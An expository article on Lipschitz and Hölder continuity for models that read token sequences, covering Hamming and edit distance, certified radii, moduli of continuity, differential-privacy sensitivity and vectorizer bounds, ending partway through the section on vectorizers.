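# Lipschitz and Hölder continuity for models that read token sequences

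## What does it mean for a text model to be continuous?

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The property comes from nineteenth-century analysis, where inputs and outputs are real numbers. Machine-learning researchers use it to measure how sensitive a neural network is to small changes in its input, and to prove that changes below a certain size cannot alter its answer. Much of that work concerns images, whose pixels can brighten or darken by tiny amounts. Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, because the distance between two texts is a whole number of edits. The definitions still make sense for text, but some become trivial, and others depend on choices that do not arise for images, such as whether to count edits to letters or to words.

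A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are single characters, whole words or pieces of words from a finite list called the vocabulary. A text model is a function that takes a finite sequence of tokens and returns a list of numbers called scores. A topic classifier returns one score per topic and predicts the topic with the highest score. A language model returns one score for every token that could come next.

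Such functions can be brittle. A spam filter that catches a message may let it through once the sender misspells a word. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model errs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that an attacker can find these inputs with little computation, but they rarely occur by accident, so a model can do well on ordinary test data even when many of them lie close to that data. A bound on how much the model's scores can change per edit would rule out the nearest ones.

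### The condition, and why plain continuity is empty

For real inputs, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard definition. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number C such that, for all inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ C · ‖u − v‖,

where the bars stand for the ordinary length of a vector. The least C that works is the Lipschitz constant. It is a worst-case exchange rate between input change and output change, and it holds everywhere at once. Take the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues show that its constant is 1/4, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature. If its input moves by 0.2, its output moves by at most 0.05, wherever on the curve one starts. Constants also multiply: if one function feeds its output into another, the constant of the whole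 is at most the product of the two.

Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down the inequality in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. According to Brau and colleagues, his version raised the input distance to a power. Mathematicians now call this a Hölder condition, and the Lipschitz condition is the case where the exponent is 1.

The inequality needs only a distance, so the inputs don't have to be numbers. Brau and colleagues state it for any two metric spaces. A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The condition therefore applies to text once someone chooses a metric on texts.

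The ordinary definition of continuity also applies to functions on texts, but it is not useful here because every function satisfies it. A function f is continuous at x if, for every tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that all inputs closer to x than δ have outputs within ε of f(x). Two different texts are always at least 1 apart, so if δ = 1/2, the only text closer to x than δ is x itself, and the requirement holds whatever f is. The same δ works for every x and every ε, so every function on texts is also *uniformly* continuous. This includes functions that nobody would call stable, such as a cryptographic hash, which engineers design so that any edit scrambles the output.

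The Lipschitz condition is only slightly harder to satisfy. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of a given length, so every function on them has a finite Lipschitz constant. Functions with bounded outputs, such as probabilities, also satisfy the condition. If no two outputs differ by more than 1, then C = 1 works, because distinct texts are at least 1 apart. The condition can fail only if texts can have any length and the outputs are unbounded. For example, the square of a text's length fails, because adding a token to a text of length n raises the square by 2n + 1, and no single C is that large for every n.

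Brau and colleagues note that a classifier on real inputs cannot be Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer, because the predicted class jumps at the boundary between two regions. The literature therefore applies the condition to the scores instead of the predicted label. On text, two different inputs are at least one edit apart, so every classifier is Lipschitz with constant 1 if different labels count as being at distance 1. For text, then, only the size of the constant is informative. If the score lies between 0 and 1, a constant of 1 is no restriction, while a constant of 0.01 means that moving the score by a half takes at least fifty edits.

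### Hamming distance and edit distance

The constant's meaning depends on how one counts changes. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, use the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two sequences of the same length differ. In their example, "the quick brown fox" becomes "the slow blue fox", a distance of 2 in words. The Hamming distance covers only substitutions, because adding or dropping a word makes the lengths differ and leaves the distance undefined.

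The *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. It is a metric on sequences of all lengths. Because it is symmetric, a text y lies within r edits of x exactly when x lies within r edits of y, a fact with a practical use that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. Symmetry can fail if only some of the operations are allowed. With deletions alone, for example, one can get from "cats" to "cat" but not back, which is why *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) writes its distance with an arrow.

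The Hamming distance between two sequences can be much larger than the edit distance. For example, abcdef and bcdefa differ at all six positions, so their Hamming distance is 6. Their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the a at the front of abcdef and inserting an a at the end gives bcdefa. One edit is not enough, since a single edit that keeps the length the same must be a substitution, which changes only one position.

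| Pair | Unit | Hamming | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcdef / abcxef | letters | 1 | 1 |
| abcdef / bcdefa | letters | 6 | 2 |
| abcdef / abcdefg | letters | undefined | 1 |
| the quick brown fox / the slow blue fox | words | 2 | 2 |
| the quick brown fox / the slow blue fox | characters | undefined | 9 |

For sequences of equal length, a Lipschitz constant for edit distance is also a Lipschitz constant for Hamming distance. One way to turn one sequence into the other is to substitute a new symbol at each position where they differ. Edit distance counts the fewest edits needed, so it never exceeds Hamming distance. If a model's output changes by at most C times the edit distance, it therefore also changes by at most C times the Hamming distance.

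A model with a small Lipschitz constant under Hamming distance can have a large one under edit distance. For example, a model might score inputs of length n by counting the positions at which they differ from ababab…. One substitution changes this score by at most 1, so the constant under Hamming distance is 1. Shifting the sequence to bababa… takes only two edits but raises the score from 0 to n. The constant under edit distance is therefore at least n/2, which is 500 for a text of a thousand symbols. For sequences of equal length n, the edit-distance constant is never more than n/2 times the Hamming constant. If two such sequences are one edit apart, their Hamming distance is also 1, and if they are two or more edits apart, their Hamming distance cannot exceed n, so it is at most n/2 times their edit distance. The example is artificial, but any model whose computation depends on absolute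 positions can have the same problem, since inserting one word at the start moves everything after it.

### Shares of a text, and the choice of unit

A count of changes ignores the length of the text. Two changed words are half of a four-word sentence and a five-hundredth of a thousand-word article. The *relative Hamming distance* divides the number of changed positions by the length, and Catellier and colleagues state several of their bounds in terms of this ratio. For texts of fixed length T, a Lipschitz constant of C per unit of relative distance equals C/T per changed token. The relative scale suits models that average over a text. It can also make them look better than they are, because one per cent of a 5,000-word contract is fifty words, enough to reverse what the parties agreed.

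Dividing an edit distance by length is less safe because the result may not be a metric. Suppose we divide by the length of the longer sequence. The distance from ab to aba is then 1/3, and so is the distance from aba to ba, but the distance from ab to ba is 2/2 = 1. This violates the triangle inequality, so arguments that chain small steps together are no longer valid.

The unit in which edits are counted matters as much as the distance formula, so robustness "to two edits" can mean quite different things in two papers. Changing "quick" to "slow" is one word edit but five character edits. A guarantee against one word substitution covers every misspelling of that word that is in the vocabulary, whereas a guarantee against one character edit covers only changes that a single character edit can make. Tokens don't correspond neatly to either words or characters, because the tokenizer decides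 where they begin and end. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured five tokenizer families and found that character edits disturbed the token sequence about six to ten times as much as word edits at the same noise level.

### Can results for Hamming distance be reused?

Hamming distance is much easier to handle than edit distance. A program can compute Hamming distance in a single pass. For edit distance, Bhattacharya, Dey and colleagues (2025) restate the known result, in *Constant Rate Isometric Embeddings of Hamming Metric into Edit Metric*, that no algorithm takes substantially less than quadratic time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory, is false. It would therefore be convenient to have a map φ that rewrites each text as another sequence, so that the Hamming distance between φ(x) and φ(y) tracks the edit distance between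 x and y. One could then apply a model with a good Hamming constant to φ(x).

If the translation φ never shrinks a distance, its *distortion* D is the largest factor by which it stretches one. Lipschitz constants multiply under composition, so if a model has constant C under Hamming distance, applying φ first gives a constant of at most C·D under edit distance. By the argument above, leaving the text unchanged gives a distortion of n/2 between texts of length n. The question is how much a better choice of φ can reduce this.

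Theoretical computer scientists have studied this for binary strings, often with the ℓ1 distance as the target. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' coordinates, and for binary strings it equals Hamming distance. *Low distortion embeddings for edit distance* (Ostrovsky and Rabani, 2007) constructs a map into ℓ1 with distortion 2 to the power O(√(log n · log log n)). This grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, so for long strings it is far smaller than n/2.

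*Improved lower bounds for embeddings into L1* (Krauthgamer and Rabani, 2006) proves that the distortion of any map from edit distance into ℓ1 must grow at least in proportion to log n. The proof uses two kinds of small change, flipping one bit and shifting the string by moving its first symbol to the end (abcdef becomes bcdefa). Each takes at most two edits, while the edit distance between two random strings is typically proportional to n. A map with low distortion would yield a two-label classifier that separates many distant pairs of strings but hardly ever changes its label under a flip or a shift. The paper shows that no such classifier exists. If a classifier splits the strings into two groups of comparable size, its label changes on at least a share of order (log n)/n of all flips and shifts. This limit on stability holds for any architecture, but only for uniformly random strings,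 which real text does not resemble.

Randomness helps when the number of edits is small. In *Streaming algorithms for embedding and computing edit distance*, Chakraborty, Goldenberg and Koucký (2015) built a random map from strings of length n to strings of length 3n. For any two strings k edits apart, with probability at least 2/3, the Hamming distance between their images is between k/2 and a constant times k², regardless of n. The map moves a pointer along the input. At each step it writes down the symbol under the pointer, then either advances the pointer or leaves it in place, following a random rule that depends on the step and the symbol. Under the same random rules, two strings produce the same output while their pointers are on equal symbols. At a mismatch, the pointers begin to move independently, and the gap between them changes at random until it matches the shift between the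 two strings, after which the outputs agree again.

This result is of limited use for robustness guarantees because the probability of 2/3 applies to one pair of strings at a time, while a guarantee has to cover every text within k edits at once. Once the random rules are fixed, some of those texts may be mapped far away. Averaging the model's output over many draws of the rules could address this, since the average is a fixed function and the statement then applies to each neighbour separately. But the distances have a heavy tail, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that the *expected* Hamming distance between the images of any two different strings is proportional to n, even when the strings are one edit apart. The constants in the proof are also large. It allows a failure probability of about 12/√c for a bound of c·k², so reducing that probability to a tenth requires c = 14,400, which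 makes the bound too loose to give a useful guarantee for a paragraph of text.

In the opposite direction, Bhattacharya and colleagues map binary strings of length n to binary strings of length 8n so that the edit distance between the images equals the Hamming distance between the originals. They interleave the input bits with fixed patterns so that any misaligned comparison requires many edits. The space of strings under edit distance therefore contains exact copies of the space under Hamming distance, and a limit on what Lipschitz functions can do under Hamming distance also holds under edit distance, at eight times the length.

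Known conversions from Hamming distance to edit distance weaken a result by a factor that grows with the length of the text or the number of edits. Huang and colleagues avoid conversion by deriving their edit-distance bounds directly from the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest sequence obtainable from both by deletions alone.

### Margin, certified radius and verified accuracy

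A bound on how fast the scores can change shows whether a prediction can change when it is combined with the *margin*, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If a classifier gives "sports" 0.7 and "politics" 0.2, with all other topics lower, its margin is 0.5. The prediction cannot change while the margin is positive, so if each edit reduces it by at most 0.2, the prediction stays the same after any two edits. This guarantee requires both the bound and the margin. Brau and colleagues stress that a large margin alone is no evidence of robustness, since an unconstrained network may lose it within a very short distance.

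A *certified radius* is a number of edits within which a given model's prediction on a given input provably does not change. It is a lower bound, so the prediction may well survive more edits than the proof covers. A certified prediction can still be wrong. If the model labels a sports report as politics, a certified radius of 2 means that it will still do so after any one or two edits.

*Verified accuracy* at k is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least k. At k = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. It cannot rise as k grows, and it can fall steeply. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) reports that a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant has an accuracy of 74.8% on AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, but a verified accuracy of 38.8% at one character edit and 13.9% at two.

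These figures are a different kind of evidence from a failed attack. An attack searches for an edit that changes the prediction. Finding one proves that the prediction can be changed, but finding none may mean only that the search was too weak. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence, show that it withstands the known attacks, and then see stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it. A failed search proves that no such edit exists only if it covers every possibility, which is feasible for very small radii at most. A text of 100 letters over a 26-letter alphabet has about 5,000 neighbours at one edit, which is few enough to try them all. At three edits, substitutions alone give about 2.5 billion.

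Certificates therefore give a lower bound, and attacks an upper bound, on the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any k edits. This share is at least the model's verified accuracy and at most its accuracy under the best attack anyone has tried. For the AG-News network at one edit, the share is at least 38.8%, the verified accuracy, and at most 74.8%, the ordinary accuracy. The 36-point gap includes both inputs on which the network is fragile and inputs on which it is stable but the proof is too coarse to show it, and we can't tell how many there are of each from the verified accuracy alone.

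## How do Lipschitz and Hölder conditions relate when distances are whole numbers?

A Hölder condition bounds the change in a function's output by a power of the input distance. A function f satisfies it with exponent β and constant C if, for all inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · d(x, y)^β,

where d(x, y) is the distance between the inputs. The exponent β = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. In real analysis, exponents below 1 usually serve to admit functions that are too steep to be Lipschitz. Catellier and colleagues, who state both conditions for texts of a fixed length under Hamming distance, remark that for texts the relation is the other way round, and Lipschitz continuity is the weaker property.

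### Which condition is stronger?

When distances are whole numbers, any function that satisfies the Hölder condition with exponent β ≤ 1 is also Lipschitz with the same constant C. This is because two different texts are at a distance d of at least 1, so d^β ≤ d. By the same argument, a smaller exponent gives a stricter condition for the same C. This holds for edit distance and any other integer-valued metric, meaning a distance that takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. With C = 1, 100 edits can change the value of a Lipschitz function by up to 100, but that of a function with exponent 1/2 by at most 10. A single edit can change either value by at most 1.

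Real numbers can be less than 1 apart, and then d^β is larger than d. The square root function on [0, 1] satisfies the Hölder condition with exponent 1/2, but it is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without bound near 0. Between 0 and 0.0001, its output changes by 0.01, a hundred times as much as the input.

Catellier and colleagues contrast texts with the real line, on which, they write, Lipschitz continuity implies Hölder continuity. This is true only on bounded sets. If no two points are more than D apart, then

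d = d^(1−β) · d^β ≤ D^(1−β) · d^β,

so a Lipschitz function with constant C satisfies the Hölder condition with constant C · D^(1−β). *Duality and distance formulas in Lipschitz-Hölder spaces* (2019) accordingly states the inclusion for compact metric spaces, which are always bounded. On the whole line it fails for the simplest function there is, f(x) = x. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, but a Hölder condition with β below 1 would require d ≤ C · d^β, or d^(1−β) ≤ C, for every distance d, and distances on the line have no upper limit.

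Two texts of the same length T have Hamming distance at most T, so the calculation above with D = T turns a Lipschitz constant C into a Hölder constant C · T^(1−β). At any fixed length, the same functions satisfy both conditions. The conditions differ in how their constants grow with length. For β = 1/2 and texts of 10,000 tokens, the factor T^(1−β) is 100. No smaller factor works in general, as the number of a's in a text shows. This number changes by at most 1 per substitution, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But it differs by T between a text of all b's and a text of all a's, so its Hölder constant is at least T/T^β = T^(1−β).

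If texts can have any length, the two conditions admit different functions. Take edit distance, and let f(x) be the number of tokens in x. One edit changes the length by at most 1, so f is Lipschitz with constant 1. But the empty text and a text of n tokens are n edits apart, and their values differ by n. A Hölder condition would need n ≤ C · n^β for every n, which is false for every β below 1. The square root of the length does satisfy the condition with exponent 1/2. For lengths m ≥ n,

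(√m − √n)² ≤ (√m − √n)(√m + √n) = m − n,

so √m and √n differ by at most √(m − n), and m − n is at most the edit distance.

Bounded scores are always Lipschitz, and they satisfy the Hölder condition for every positive exponent, because different texts are at least one edit apart. The logarithm of one plus the length also satisfies it for every positive exponent, although it is unbounded. On a real interval, the exponent describes how steep a function can be over very short distances. Texts have no such distances, so for them the exponent describes how quickly the effects of many edits add up.

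Dividing the Hamming distance by T again reverses which condition is stronger. The relative distance r = d/T is at most 1, so r ≤ r^β, and a function that is Lipschitz in r with constant C satisfies the Hölder condition in r with the same C. Conversely, a function that satisfies the Hölder condition in r with constant C is Lipschitz in r with constant C·T^(1−β), because different texts have r ≥ 1/T. For example, the square root of the share of a's in a text satisfies the Hölder condition in r with exponent 1/2 and constant 1 at every length. But changing one b to an a in a text of all b's moves it from 0 to 1/√T over a relative distance of 1/T, so its Lipschitz constant is at least √T.

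| Distance | Values | With the same C | Factor for the converse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, texts of any length | 0, 1, 2, … | Hölder implies Lipschitz | none is large enough |
| Hamming distance, length T | 0, 1, …, T | Hölder implies Lipschitz | T^(1−β) |
| Relative Hamming distance, length T | 0, 1/T, …, 1 | Lipschitz implies Hölder | T^(1−β) |
| Real interval of length 1 | 0 to 1 | Lipschitz implies Hölder | none is large enough |
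| Whole real line | 0 upwards | neither implies the other | none is large enough |

Knowing which condition each of two models satisfies is not enough to tell which is more stable, because the constants also matter. Suppose that changing d tokens in a text of T tokens moves one model's output by at most d/T and another's by at most √(d/T). The first bound is Lipschitz in d with constant 1/T, and the second is Hölder with exponent 1/2 and constant 1/√T. For whole-number distances, the Hölder condition is the stronger kind because it implies the Lipschitz condition with the same constant. Here the constants differ, and the first model has the tighter bound. In a text of 10,000 tokens, changing 100 tokens moves the first output by at most 0.01 and the second by at most 0.1.

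### Why single edits are enough to check

A Lipschitz condition covers all pairs of texts, including pairs that have nothing in common. For edit distance, one only needs to check the pairs that are one edit apart. Suppose no single edit changes f by more than L, and let x and y be k edits apart. Some sequence of k edits leads from x to y through texts x₀ = x, x₁, …, x_k = y. By the triangle inequality,

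|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |f(x₀) − f(x₁)| + … + |f(x_(k−1)) − f(x_k)| ≤ k · L.

So f is Lipschitz with constant L. If L is the largest change that one edit can cause, no smaller constant works, because texts one edit apart are at distance 1.

The argument needs a *path metric*, a distance under which one can get between any two points k apart in k steps of length one without leaving the space. Hamming distance on all texts of a given length is a path metric, because one can change the differing positions one at a time. So is the shortest-path distance in any connected graph, where a graph is a set of points with links between some of them. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) describes the Lipschitz property informally by single steps on a grid and formally by all pairs of points in a graph. The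 chain argument makes the two descriptions equivalent.

A more general form of the argument comes from coarse geometry, the study of metric spaces at large scales. *Analytic, geometric and measured aspects of lamplighter-like groups* (2026) works with large-scale Lipschitz maps, whose output distance is at most c · d + c′ for some constants c and c′. On texts, these maps are also Lipschitz in the ordinary sense, because distinct texts have d ≥ 1 and so c · d + c′ ≤ (c + c′) · d. More generally, if a space has enough paths, any bound on the output distance in terms of the input distance, however fast it grows, implies a bound of this linear form.

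On texts, a Hölder condition with an exponent above 1 is equivalent to a Lipschitz condition. Suppose |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · d², where d is the edit distance between x and y. A single edit then changes f by at most C, so a chain of d edits changes it by at most C · d. Conversely, d ≤ d² because d is a whole number, so every Lipschitz function satisfies the condition with exponent 2. On the real line, however, only constant functions satisfy it. If we cut the interval between u and v into n equal parts, f changes by at most C · (|u − v|/n)² across each part, and by at most C · |u − v|²/n in total. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so f(u) = f(v). The same proof doesn't work on texts because a single edit can't be divided into smaller ones.

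To prove a Hölder condition with exponent β below 1 for a text model, one has to bound the change in f for every number of edits, not only for single edits. If one edit changes f by at most C, then k edits change it by at most C · k, but the change can exceed C · k^β, as it does when f is the length of a text. *Duality and distance formulas in Lipschitz-Hölder spaces* treats Hölder functions as a special kind of Lipschitz function, which helps explain why single edits are not enough. For β below 1, d^β is a metric, and a Hölder condition for d is a Lipschitz condition for d^β. But d^β is not a path metric. With β = 1/2, two texts four edits apart are at distance 2, while every path of single edits between them has length at least 4.

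The one-edit rule shortens proofs, but the constant is still hard to compute because there are far too many texts to try. Lange and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether a function given as a circuit has a Lipschitz constant of at most c is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm probably doesn't exist. For functions on binary strings of length n, it is easier to distinguish a Lipschitz function from one that would have to change on at least a share s of all inputs to become Lipschitz. Sampling can do this with a modest error probability, using a number of evaluations proportional to n/s. But a function can be Lipschitz on nearly all inputs and still have adversarial examples among the rest.

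One might instead repair an existing model while it runs. Lange and colleagues study programs called local filters, which evaluate a given function at several inputs and return the values of a nearby Lipschitz function. A filter must leave the original function unchanged if it was already Lipschitz. For binary strings of length n, a target constant of 1 and outputs between 0 and r, they prove that the number of evaluations any such filter needs in the worst case grows like a power of n/r, with an exponent proportional to r. A score between 0 and 1 with a target constant of 0.01 corresponds to r = 100, which makes the number of evaluations prohibitive. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over random alterations of the input, avoids this limit because it is allowed to change functions that were already Lipschitz.

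### When single edits are not enough

The one-edit rule can fail if some of the intermediate texts lie outside the space, as happens for edit distance on texts of a single fixed length. Going from 010 to 101 takes two edits, deleting the first 0 and adding a 1 at the end, but the text in between has only two symbols. A path that stays within three-symbol texts can use only substitutions, and it needs three of them.

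In *Levenshtein Graphs*, Ruth and Lladser (2021) take all strings with lengths from k₁ to k₂ and link those that are one edit apart. They show that the shortest path between any two strings equals their edit distance exactly when k₁ < k₂ or k₁ = k₂ ≤ 2. If k₁ = k₂ > 2, the shortest path equals the Hamming distance, which can be larger than the edit distance. Two consecutive lengths are enough because any insertions and deletions that cancel out in length can be done in pairs, so the length changes by at most one before it returns.

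The rule therefore holds for a model that accepts every text up to some maximum length, but not for one that accepts only inputs of a single length, such as DNA fragments of exactly 100 bases. For a fixed-length model, checking single substitutions gives only the constant for Hamming distance. The constant for edit distance can be much larger, as it was for the score that counts differences from ababab…. Ruth and Lladser prove that Hamming and edit distance agree for two strings of equal length if one of them has at most two blocks of repeated symbols, as 000111 does.

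The paths can also be missing because only some texts are valid. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, chosen so that changing any single digit makes the number invalid. Any two valid numbers of the same length therefore differ in at least two positions. A function on these numbers has no one-edit changes, so the largest one-edit change can't be used to find its Lipschitz constant.

Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2012), in *Differentially Private Data Analysis of Social Networks via Restricted Sensitivity*, meet the same difficulty with statistics about social networks. They want to know how strongly a statistic can react if one considers only plausible networks, for instance those in which nobody has more than 5,000 friends. Since a path between two plausible networks may lead through implausible ones, they define the constant as the largest ratio |f(x) − f(y)|/d(x, y) over *all* pairs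 of plausible networks, and still measure d through all networks. For text, the corresponding set might be all grammatical sentences. (Restricting the edits, say to synonyms, is a different matter, because it changes the distance itself.)

If a score passes this all-pairs test on a set A of allowed texts, one can extend it to every text without raising the constant. Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, uses the formula

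F(x) = the minimum, over all y in A, of f(y) + C · d(x, y).

For x in A, choosing y = x gives the value f(x), and no other y gives less, because f(x) ≤ f(y) + C · d(x, y). For any two texts x and x′, the triangle inequality gives

f(y) + C · d(x, y) ≤ f(y) + C · d(x′, y) + C · d(x, x′),

and taking the minimum over y on both sides gives F(x) ≤ F(x′) + C · d(x, x′). So a score that is stable on sensible texts always has a version that is stable on nonsense as well. Blocki and colleagues construct a similar extension and point out that computing it is inefficient in general. For text, a direct evaluation of F would search through the whole set A.

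### The modulus of continuity

The *modulus of continuity* ω describes how the effect of edits builds up, which a single constant can't show. ω(k) is the largest difference in output between two inputs at most k apart. A function is Lipschitz with constant C if ω(k) ≤ C · k for every k, and it satisfies the Hölder condition if ω(k) ≤ C · k^β. Real analysis mostly studies ω near zero, but distances between texts are whole numbers, so ω is zero below k = 1 and only its growth from there on matters.

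For a path metric, ω is subadditive, which means that

ω(j + k) ≤ ω(j) + ω(k).

If x and y are at most j + k edits apart, a shortest path between them passes through a text z that is at most j edits from x and at most k from y. The change from x to y is at most the sum of the changes from x to z and from z to y, so ω is subadditive: ω(j + k) ≤ ω(j) + ω(k). Applying this repeatedly gives ω(k) ≤ k · ω(1), the one-edit rule again. But a bound for several edits at once can be much more useful. If ω(1) ≤ 0.3 and ω(5) ≤ 0.5, ten edits could change the score by 3 according to the first bound alone, but the second limits the change to 1. Subadditivity fails on valid card numbers, where ω(1) is zero while ω(2) can be any size.

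The modulus measures the worst case over all texts, and f may change much less around most of them. *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (Asi and Duchi, 2020) defines a *local* modulus ω(x; k), the largest change in f between x and any input within k substitutions of it. Similarly, we can define the local Lipschitz constant at x as the least C such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · d(x, y) for every y. The global constant is the supremum of the local constants. The local constant at x is enough to certify a prediction there.

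*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* uses this for networks that first turn each character into a vector. Its global bound contains the largest distance between the vectors of any two characters in the alphabet. Near a given text, the bound can consider only pairs in which at least one character occurs in the text. Two rare symbols with very different vectors then don't increase the bound for texts that contain neither.

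However, the one-edit rule does not hold locally. Suppose a spam filter's score is 1 if a message contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. For a message with neither word, no single word edit changes the score, so ω(x; 1) = 0, but inserting both words raises the score to 1. To bound the effect of k edits on x by k times the one-edit bound, that bound has to hold at every text up to k − 1 edits away from x. Trying all single edits of a message can therefore show whether its prediction survives one edit, but not whether it survives two.

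A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 has a global Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, unless it always gives the same answer, in which case the constant is 0. On any path of single edits between two texts with different answers, at least one edit must change the output by 1. The Hölder constant has the same value for every exponent. An excellent spam filter therefore has the same constant as an erratic one. If a model outputs scores that can change gradually, the constant can help distinguish stable models from unstable ones.

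### From a constant to a certified radius

Let m be the margin at x. Suppose the margin of the class predicted at x, as a function of the text, satisfies a Hölder condition with constant C and exponent β. After k edits the margin is still at least m − C · k^β, and the prediction stands as long as this is positive. The certified radius is therefore

the largest whole number k with C · k^β < m,

or, equivalently, the largest whole number below (m/C)^(1/β). Here C belongs to the margin. If one only knows that each class's score has constant c, then C can be as large as 2c, because an edit may lower one score while it raises another.

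If the margin m is 3 and C = 1, then with β = 1, k must be below 3, so the radius is 2. With β = 1/2, √k must be below 3, so k must be below 9 and the radius is 8. With β = 1/3, the radius is 26. A smaller exponent doesn't change the bound for the first edit, because C · 1^β = C for every β. If the margin is no larger than C, the radius is therefore 0 for any exponent.

These radii compare exponents at the same C, but in practice the constants differ too. For a text of 100 tokens and a margin of 0.5, suppose one proof bounds the change in the margin by k/100 and another by √(k/100). The first bound gives a radius of 49. The second gives a radius of 24 despite its smaller exponent, because its constant is 1/10 rather than 1/100.

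The inequality has to be strict because two classes are tied at a margin of 0, and the prediction then depends on how the program breaks ties. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* defines robustness with a positive margin, but it gives the radius as m/C rounded down, which is one too many when m/C is a whole number. Suppose a model's margin is 3 minus the number of exclamation marks in the text. One edit changes the margin by at most 1, so C = 1, and a text without exclamation marks has m = 3. Rounding down gives a radius of 3, but adding three exclamation marks brings the margin to 0. The correct formula rounds m/C up and subtracts 1, which gives 2. The difference should hardly affect the accuracies in that paper, because exact ties are rare for network scores with many decimal places, but it matters more for scores that are counts, such as votes.

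The same paper sharpens the radius by computing one for each rival class and taking the smallest. Suppose "sports" leads "politics" by 0.5 and "business" by 0.9, and one edit can change the first lead by at most 0.2 and the second by at most 0.5. Politics cannot overtake within two edits, since 2 × 0.2 is less than 0.5. Business is guaranteed to stay behind for only one edit, since 2 × 0.5 exceeds 0.9. The radius is therefore 1, and business limits it even though politics has the second-highest score. If a method supplies a modulus that is not a power of k, as smoothing methods may, the margin's modulus ω(x; k) can replace C · k^β.

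In principle, every classifier, however erratic, has scores for which the formula is exact. For any function f and any answer t, Asi and Duchi consider the least number of substitutions that turn x into an input with answer t. By the triangle inequality, this number changes by at most 1 per substitution, and it is positive exactly where the answer is not t. If it equals 5, the formula with C = 1 rules out the answer t for up to four substitutions, and some choice of five produces it. The number is hard to compute for a general classifier because this requires searching the whole neighbourhood of x.

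### Bounded differences and sensitivity

Probability theory and privacy research use the same one-edit condition under other names. In probability it is called the *bounded differences* property. Combes gives each position its own bound, so changing only position i changes f by at most cᵢ. This is equivalent to a Lipschitz condition with constant 1 for a weighted Hamming distance, in which a difference at position i counts as cᵢ. Such weights would suit a news classifier whose output depends more on the headline than on the body.

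McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far f strays from its average when the positions are independent random variables. The probability that f exceeds its mean by at least t is at most

exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + c_n²)).

If changing any one of 1,000 tokens can move the score by at most 0.001, an adversary who changes all of them might move it by 1. If the tokens are random and independent, the probability that the score exceeds its mean by 0.1 or more is at most e^(−20), about two in a billion. This bound does not apply directly to real text, because the words depend on each other, but it does apply to random alterations that a program makes independently at each position.

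Combes extends the inequality to functions that have bounded differences only on a set of likely inputs and may behave arbitrarily elsewhere. The proof replaces f with the extension F described above, which adds a term to the bound for the probability that an input falls outside the set. Worst-case robustness can't make an exception for unlikely inputs, because an attacker can search for them.

In *differential privacy*, a data curator adds random noise to a published statistic so that the result reveals little about any one person. Each dataset is a sequence of records, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. The *global sensitivity* of the statistic, written ω(1) above, is its largest change between neighbours. By the chain argument, it equals the Lipschitz constant under Hamming distance. The standard Laplace mechanism adds noise in proportion to it. Asi and Duchi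 explain that the curator cannot simply use the smaller local sensitivity ω(x; 1), because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could itself reveal information. A robustness certificate does not have to keep the text secret, so it can safely use a local constant.

An underestimated constant invalidates the guarantee in both fields. Lange and colleagues cite earlier work that found serious underestimates in differential privacy libraries, even for functions as simple as sums.

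## Which ways of turning text into vectors satisfy these conditions?

A neural network computes with real numbers, so a text model first has to turn its token sequence into a vector, using a program called a *vectorizer*. If changing one token can move the vector a long way, a small Lipschitz constant in the rest of the network doesn't help much. Catellier and colleagues study three common vectorizers. For each vectorizer φ, they bound the Euclidean distance between φ(x) and φ(y), where x and y are texts of the same length T that differ in k tokens.

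### Concatenated token vectors

The simplest method gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector and joins the vectors of a text end to end into one long vector. It cuts off texts beyond a maximum length and pads shorter ones with zeros. The token vectors can be *one-hot*, with a 1 in the token's own coordinate and 0 everywhere else, or learned from data. Many models also encode each token's position.

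Replacing the token at position t changes only the t-th block of the long vector, and the position information in that block stays the same. Let M be the largest distance between any two token vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(y) is the sum of the squared distances in the k changed blocks, so

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² ≤ k · M², and therefore ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ M · √k.

Concatenation thus satisfies the Hölder condition with exponent 1/2 and constant M at every length. For whole-number distances, this is stronger than a Lipschitz condition with the same constant. No better bound holds for all texts. For example, any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so replacing k tokens moves a concatenation of one-hot vectors by exactly √(2k).

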